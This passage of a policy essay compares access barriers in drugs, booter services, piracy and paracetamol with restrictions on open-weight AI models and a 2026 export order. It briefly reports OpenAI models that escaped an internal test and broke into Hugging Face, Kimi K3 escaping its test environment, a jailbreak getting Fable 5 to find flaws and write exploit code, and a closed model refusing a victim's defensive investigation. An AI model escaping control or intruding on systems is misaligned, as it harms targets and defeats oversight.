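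The operation would have looked like a lasting success to anyone who counted only visits to the returning sites. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business, or that customers switched to other services or methods. The initial fall may be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and the operation had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Operators had become faster at getting a new address working. After the first operation, 23 of the original 48 services never returned. That had also removed many of the less committed operators, so the second operation mostly targeted people who had already shown they would persist.

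A booter operator needs little more than a new web address and a way to tell customers about it, whereas drug makers need chemicals. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ephedrine, an important ingredient of methamphetamine. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, only nine factories in the world produced ephedrine and a closely related chemical, so makers had few alternatives.

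Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) report in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Many of these users were presumably dependent on the drug, so a shortage can evidently affect people who want something badly. But the effects were largely temporary, and the study found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

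Later state laws restricted over-the-counter medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Having fewer laboratories may not reduce the supply much if large producers make up the difference. Small producers had dominated the Czech market before similar rules took effect there. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes organised crime becoming more involved afterwards, with little sign that the rules reduced poisonings.

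### Impulsive and planned acts

In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Interviews with people who had survived overdoses had shown that many acted on impulse and took whatever was in the house. Smaller packs can reduce the amount at home during a crisis, although they do not stop someone who plans ahead.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, compared deaths in England and Wales up to 2009 with the number expected from the trend before the law reduced pack sizes. They estimated 17 fewer deaths every three months, with a plausible range from 9 to 25. This was a fall of 43%, or 765 deaths over eleven and a quarter years. When they assumed that deaths would have stayed level without the law instead of continuing to rise, the estimated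 fall was 35%.

People did not overdose less often after the law. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, report that Oxford hospital staff treated an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year before the law and 602 a year afterwards. Earlier research by the same group found that people took fewer tablets per overdose. The law seems to have saved lives by making overdoses less dangerous rather than by preventing them.

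Not everyone accepts that the law caused the fall in deaths. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way. Shops also had to sell aspirin in smaller packs, which might explain the fall in aspirin deaths. But antidepressants were available only on prescription, so the pack limits cannot explain the fall in deaths involving them.

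Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, sympathised with readers who found this conclusion puzzling, since average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154. With five more years of data, Hawton and colleagues allowed for the decline in other poisonings and got almost the same result as before. But they no longer found a sudden drop if they dated the change to January 1998, when smaller packs began to appear. Research in Scotland had found no effect on deaths. The law probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765.

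Stricter limits may not add much. Ireland introduced even smaller packs in 2001, but Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of Australian patients, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses. It suggests that they will do little for people who harm themselves repeatedly, and that these people need follow-up care.

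A warning can also reach people before they have firmly decided to act. Many booter customers wrongly believed that the attacks were legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people searching for booters that the attacks were a crime. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept growing. They think the adverts mainly discouraged new customers. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after it ended.

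### How often blocked activity moves elsewhere

Despite these cases, reviews of crime prevention suggest that displacement often doesn't happen. The criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, these contained 574 separate checks for side effects, and two reviewers judged whether each result was consistent with displacement. They saw signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or ways that the measure had not targeted. When crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

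*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

The 26% figure is the share of checks that found some sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. It is also a poor guide to displacement online, because someone can copy a file to a new site in minutes, whereas a burglar who finds new locks on one street has to get to know another.

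A more useful measure is the displaced share:

d = increase elsewhere / decrease at the blocked place

If d is 0, the barrier prevented all the activity it blocked. If d is 1, the activity simply moved. After the 2012 block, people in the heaviest group made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and 22 more to other torrent sites, which gives

d = 22 / 220 = 0.1

The true share was probably higher, because visits to other torrent sites fell in most groups over the same months and would probably have fallen in this group too without the block. Visits are also an imperfect measure of piracy, because someone can download any number of films in one visit. The calculation therefore needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the block and a measure close to the harm itself.

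### Why some effects lasted longer

| Barrier | What people could use instead | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One piracy site blocked | Many well-known sites | No lasting effect on paid viewing |
| 19 or 53 piracy sites blocked | Less familiar sites, or a VPN | At least three months |
| Largest booter closed | Several rivals | Three weeks |
| 15 booter addresses seized | One large rival and many small ones | Ten weeks |
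| 48 booters seized | Two large rivals, new services and returning ones | About six weeks at most |
| Ephedrine supply disrupted | Few sources at first | Largely temporary |
| Paracetamol packs reduced | More packs, or another method | At least eleven years, if the law was the cause |

A broad barrier usually works better than a narrow one, but the share of activity that depends on the closed sites matters more than the number of sites closed. Police seized many more booters in 2022 than in 2018, yet attacks did not stay down any longer. The 2018 operation had closed two of the three largest services, while in 2022 two services that together reported more than half of all attacks stayed open.

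A permanent rule also continues to apply after a single operation would have ended. The paracetamol limit still covers the next pack someone buys, while a booter that has returned can operate until police seize it again. The adverts worked only while the National Crime Agency kept paying for them. If a hub deletes a model, the effect is likely to be short unless staff also look for new copies.

A barrier is also more likely to stop people who act on impulse. They may never look for an alternative, and a few weeks' delay may be enough for the impulse to pass. A business that sells attacks has a continuing reason to act and can use those weeks to recover. This fits the decision rule, in which a small extra difficulty stops only people with little to gain, with the addition that some people's expected gain is short-lived.

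The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each of these factors contributes. The paracetamol law was broad and permanent and affected many impulsive acts, so any of these could explain its lasting effect.

### How model weights differ

People use up pills and chemicals, and a booter needs working servers, so a barrier to any of these can affect even people who already have them. Someone who has downloaded a model, however, can use the same file indefinitely.

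A deletion can therefore slow the growth in the number of people with a copy, but it cannot reduce that number. Suppose S people already have a model when a hub deletes it, n more would have downloaded it each month, and the deletion prevents a share k of those downloads. After t months, the number of people with a copy is

H = S + n × (1 − k) × t

With 1,000 downloads a month and k = 0.8, deleting a model after one month leaves 3,400 people with a copy a year later, 74% fewer than the 13,000 who would have one if the hub had done nothing. Deleting it after a year leaves 14,400 people with a copy a year later, only 40% fewer than the 24,000 there would otherwise be. In practice, the late deletion would probably achieve even less, because interest in a model is often greatest soon after its release.

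Piracy is the closest comparison, since a film is also a file that people can keep and copy almost for free. But people who pirate films usually want new ones and have to keep going back for them, while a fraudster may need only one model that is good enough. Controls on new releases could still affect someone who already has an older model, because better models give people a reason to come back. This matters most for tasks that older models do badly, such as building exploits.

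Piracy also has a convenient legal substitute, and some people who lost their usual sites began paying for a service such as Netflix. A careless user of an unrestricted model may likewise be just as happy with a model that has safeguards. But someone who wants to make a fake sexual image of a classmate has no acceptable substitute and may search for longer. Similar barriers could therefore reduce deliberate misuse of models by less than the British blocks reduced piracy.

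Booters are a better comparison for services that sell access to a model, since both depend on working servers. The booter data suggest that if police close a booter, rivals or new services may replace it within weeks. The cost of hardware for a very large model could slow replacement, though a seller who can rent machines from another company may avoid most of the delay.

The Czech experience also suggests that if rules mainly remove free copies and small suppliers, some users may turn to organised sellers, who may offer a more capable service.

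The four fields provide little evidence about attacks that have to succeed only once. Researchers can detect an average change across hundreds of overdoses or thousands of booter attacks, but they could learn little from counting biological attacks, which almost never happen.

### What a study of open-weight models would have to measure

A study would need a control that started on a known date and affected some models or users more than others. If a large hub deleted one family of unrestricted image models and left similar models alone, researchers could compare the two groups before and after. They could also follow the British piracy study by comparing people who had often used the deleted models with people who rarely had. The hub would probably have to share anonymized download records.

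The researchers would then have to look for copies elsewhere. Modified copies are hard to trace, and private groups may not let researchers in. If the study missed those groups, it would underestimate the displaced share and overstate the deletion's success.

Counting downloads would not be enough to measure a control's effect, because visits to returning booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) stayed low even as attacks recovered. The main outcome should be misuse itself, measured, for example, by new fake images on known abuse sites, reports from victims, or AI-run attacks on decoy servers. These are difficult to link to a particular model, because a fake image doesn't usually show which model made it and a criminal can remove many of the traces.

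This makes a real effect easy to miss. Suppose the deleted models account for 20% of all fake images and the deletion halves their use. Even if nobody switches to another model, the total falls by only 10%. Collier and colleagues found drops two to three times as large after police action, and they had data on tens of thousands of attacks a week.

The study should also cover at least a year and record how skilled and persistent users are, because an average could hide that deletion affects beginners a lot and experts not at all. New releases would complicate the results, because people abandon old models for better ones whether or not a hub deletes them. Comparing the deleted models with others of similar age and ability would help, unless the deletion sent people to those other models. Use of those models would then rise, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of deletion.

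Xu and colleagues followed licence terms from one open-weight model to the next, and 404 Media counted models that reappeared after Civitai's ban on depicting real people. Neither measured whether people made fewer abusive images. The ban is a promising event to study because it had a clear starting date and a list of deleted files. A randomised trial might be possible for milder measures. Danaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched more films legally when pirate links appeared lower in their search results. A model hub could run a similar test by showing unrestricted models less prominently to a random group of visitors, then comparing how many people in that group and among other visitors downloaded one.

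## The dispute over restrictions that mainly reach legitimate users

In July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese AI models. Within days, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies had signed an open letter against banning open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Opponents of such bans often argue that a restriction that reaches only law-abiding users is worse than none, because researchers, defenders and small firms lose a useful tool while attackers download the weights anyway.

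A restriction does more good than harm if

P > C + D

A restriction on a released model may prevent some harm, but it burdens legitimate users, including through damage from attacks that defenders can no longer stop. It can also add harm if misuse moves to places where it is harder to detect. Critics think such restrictions prevent almost no harm, in which case even a small burden on legitimate users makes them worse than having no restriction.

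### Costs to researchers, defenders and small firms

Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a strong case that a ban on Chinese open models would mainly affect legitimate users. It would hardly hurt the developers, because published weights bring them no revenue, but it would hinder experiments, safety research and cheap forms of defence. Billions of devices need protection from phishing and other attacks, and not all of their owners can pay $200 a month for a leading closed model. Stout thinks open models that run locally may be the only affordable way to protect these devices.

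Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) adds that professionals use open models to analyse sensitive data and carry out authorised security tests. Stout and Mishcon de Reya warn that restrictions could favour large AI companies. However, OpenAI and Google also signed the letter after its publication. They may have done so because they release open-weight models themselves, but they evidently didn't welcome a ban as a way to remove competitors.

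The clearest example of restrictions hurting defenders is the break-in at Hugging Face, when the company turned to an open-weight model after a closed one refused to help. Perrigo reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test, and that Hugging Face said it could not have detected them without the open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies that model as GLM-5.2, which is Chinese. A ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using it without affecting the intruders.

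But Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the closed model's safeguards made no exception for a company investigating an attack on itself. If the developer could have checked who was asking and relaxed the safeguards, Hugging Face might not have needed an open model. Anthropic already gives some trusted organisations a version of its model with fewer safeguards, although an organisation outside the programme may not have time to apply during an attack. How much a restriction hurts legitimate users therefore depends partly on what else they can get, and how quickly.

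Biologists may face a similar problem. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons.

### Whether restrictions push misuse out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can move risks instead of reducing them. If people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects many to turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where auditors can see much less. The paper compares three policies:

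- **Restriction alone** drives the most activity out of sight.
- **Restriction with supervised alternatives**, such as monitored cloud services and subsidised access, keeps more people where someone can audit them. Those who want to avoid oversight still leave.
- **Open release with checks built into processors** lets people share weights widely while someone monitors the computing. Gomes prefers this policy, but older processors without the checks would stay in use for years.

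*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests another kind of alternative, in which the US government would make developing safer open-weight models a national priority and so give legitimate users something to switch to.

Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The smugglers were evading hardware controls and the employees workplace rules, so neither case involved a restriction on open-weight models. Gomes also points to popular programs for running models on personal computers, but people adopted them while open models were freely available.

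Displacement makes a restriction counterproductive only under certain conditions. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model through hosting providers, which detect and stop a share v of them. A ban then closes this route, and a share d of the 1,000 move to private copies, where nobody stops them. The number who succeed changes from 1,000 × (1 − v) to 1,000 × d, so the ban increases misuse if

d > 1 − v

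If the providers had been stopping 40% of these people, the ban backfires when more than 60% of them move. If the providers had been stopping only 10%, it backfires only when more than 90% move. Gomes's argument is therefore strongest where providers monitor their customers well. Banning careless providers removes little oversight, though it may still harm their legitimate customers.

### Most laws, careless firms and mass-market access

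MacCarthy replies that the critics' reasoning would count against many other laws. Some people ignore the laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, but few would repeal them for that reason. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and supports banning only those that fail a safety assessment.

This reply shows that a rule can be useful even if some people disobey it, but how much harm a particular rule prevents depends on how many people give up and what they would have done otherwise.

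Legitimate firms can also cause harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. A business could run an agent that gets into a supplier's network by mistake, even if Amodei is right that few legitimate businesses want to attack anyone.

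Most people use AI through ordinary companies' products, so a rule that binds those companies can protect many people. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and customers would have little interest in using them.

This could justify a restriction that stops no attackers. For example, suppose 100,000 firms use a faulty model, and each has a 1.5% chance of a $200,000 accident. Switching to a safer model costs each firm $1,500 and cuts the chance to 0.5%.

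Harm prevented: 100,000 × (1.5% − 0.5%) × $200,000 = $200 million

Cost of switching: 100,000 × $1,500 = $150 million

The restriction saves $50 million overall. But if it also takes the model from 500 security teams that would each have used it to prevent $200,000 of damage, its cost rises by $100 million and it loses $50 million instead. Exempting the security teams would solve the problem if someone could identify them cheaply and keep impostors out.

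### The comparison with gun control

MacCarthy compares the critics' argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have greatly improved public safety. The article cites no study for this, but the comparison is useful in some respects. A gun shop and a model hub are both intermediaries that a government can regulate. If the legal source closes, a buyer must find an illegal one, which takes time and carries some risk of arrest or fraud. Some people will not bother, even if a determined buyer still succeeds.

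The comparison with guns works less well because people can copy a model for almost nothing and still have it after sharing it. If police seize 1,000 of 10,000 illegal guns, 9,000 remain, but if they delete 1,000 of 10,000 copies of a model, the people who lost theirs can copy it again from any of the other 9,000. A smuggler who brings in 100 guns can arm about 100 people, while one model file can supply everyone who wants it. Guns also need ammunition, and carrying one in public risks discovery, whereas a file can stay on an encrypted disk.

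Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Cody (2026) gives two examples in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls, after finding that it could not contain published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement between 41 countries, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. The definitions were so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies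 objected.

Encryption software, however, runs on almost any computer, while the largest open-weight models need processors that cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Governments can trace and restrict these processors much as they do guns, so the gun comparison works better for a very large model than for one that fits on a laptop.

Some of MacCarthy's other examples may be closer to released models, because pirated films and child sexual abuse material are also files. Each new copy of abuse material harms the victim further, so a law that reduces copying is valuable even if it never eliminates the material. This reasoning also applies to models for making fake sexual images, but it applies less to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

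### What export controls can reach after publication

Published weights are a poor target for export controls. In January 2025 the US government introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with about 10²⁶ calculations or more. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the requirement did not apply to weights that developers had already published. In May the government withdrew the wider rule that contained the requirement.

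Stout is much more sceptical of export controls than Khawam is, but agrees that the law can reach some points more easily than others. The table combines Stout's account of US law with the limits of each measure.

| Target | What the US government can do | What the measure leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Published file | Very little: export rules generally exclude freely published software, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials | Every existing copy |
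| Developer | Put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it | Downloads of its models, including by Americans |
| Services and purchases | Ban official purchases or restrict particular services | People who run the model themselves |
| Processors | Require a licence to export them | Processors already abroad, and smuggled ones |

Courts have already relied on the exemption for informational materials to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Putting a developer on the Entity List might delay the developer's next model by making equipment harder to get, but it would not affect someone who already has the current one. Restrictions on services mostly affect people who rent a model, as do a hosting provider's own rules.

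Governments have more power before publication, when a developer in their jurisdiction still controls the only copies. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so much of this power lies with Beijing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that China was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would cover open-weight models. A US licensing requirement for weights might also face a free-speech challenge. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

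### The order of June 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 concerned two closed models, but it illustrates the harm that restricting a compliant firm can do. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

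Khawam recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

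The order's legal basis was doubtful. Export controls normally apply when something crosses a border, but Tech Policy Press points out that a hosted model's weights can stay on American servers while people abroad use the model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that Congress was considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. A company with that much to lose may obey an order even if it could challenge it in court.

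The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, security teams that relied on Mythos 5 had gone without it for at least two weeks. People who wanted to misuse Fable 5 in the way Amazon had found could have used another model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, which is open-weight.

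Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but Cody makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available throughout. GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Z.ai also benefited from the timing. According to a July 2026 Lawfare article, it released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and marketed it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves.

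Some drawbacks remained after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

A company that can't tell forbidden customers from permitted ones has to refuse both or risk a penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. With such checks, a similar order would shut out fewer permitted customers, but every customer would have to go through them, and a determined group might still get past them. Stout notes that, by Anthropic's account, three Chinese laboratories had used its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

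An order like this against an open-weight model could stop the developer, and perhaps American hosting providers, from serving the model, but people with their own copies could keep using it. The order would therefore prevent less misuse, but it would also burden legitimate users with their own hardware less than the June order did. Most of the burden would fall on customers who rent the model, many of them small firms.

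### What each side would have to show

Critics of a restriction would have to show that nearly everyone who wants to misuse the model could still do so, and that legitimate users would lose something they can't easily replace. The Hugging Face case shows that such losses happen, but not how often. Better evidence would include the number of security teams that depend on open models and the extra time they take to fix flaws without them.

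Supporters would have to show that the restriction reduces misuse or accidents, not just downloads, and that exemptions for researchers and defenders work in practice. Barriers in other fields have sometimes reduced harm for years and sometimes failed within weeks, so neither side can assume it knows whether a restriction will work.

Much of the disagreement is about these facts, and the two sides are closer on policy than their slogans suggest. Perrigo reports that Amodei, like MacCarthy, opposes a ban on open-weight models. Amodei wants governments to test every model, open or closed, above a certain capability level before release and to base decisions on the results. Özcan and colleagues also want developers to base how openly they release a model on its demonstrated safety. Stout would concentrate on the companies that provide access to models, because they can see how customers use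 the models.

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about the evidence so far, because people disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) asks for extraordinary evidence before a government blocks a release, and would allow a block only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Buytaert accepts that the best opposing argument is that nobody can recall released weights. A government can lift a mistaken restriction, as one did in June, but that doesn't help a company that suffered a break-in while its security team lacked the right tool.

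The burden of proof matters most for rare catastrophes. Suppose a restriction costs legitimate users $150 million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the restriction lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, its expected benefit is $100 million a year, which is less than its cost. If it lowers the chance by 0.1 points, the expected benefit is $1 billion. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that decades of records might not be enough to tell which reduction is closer to the truth.
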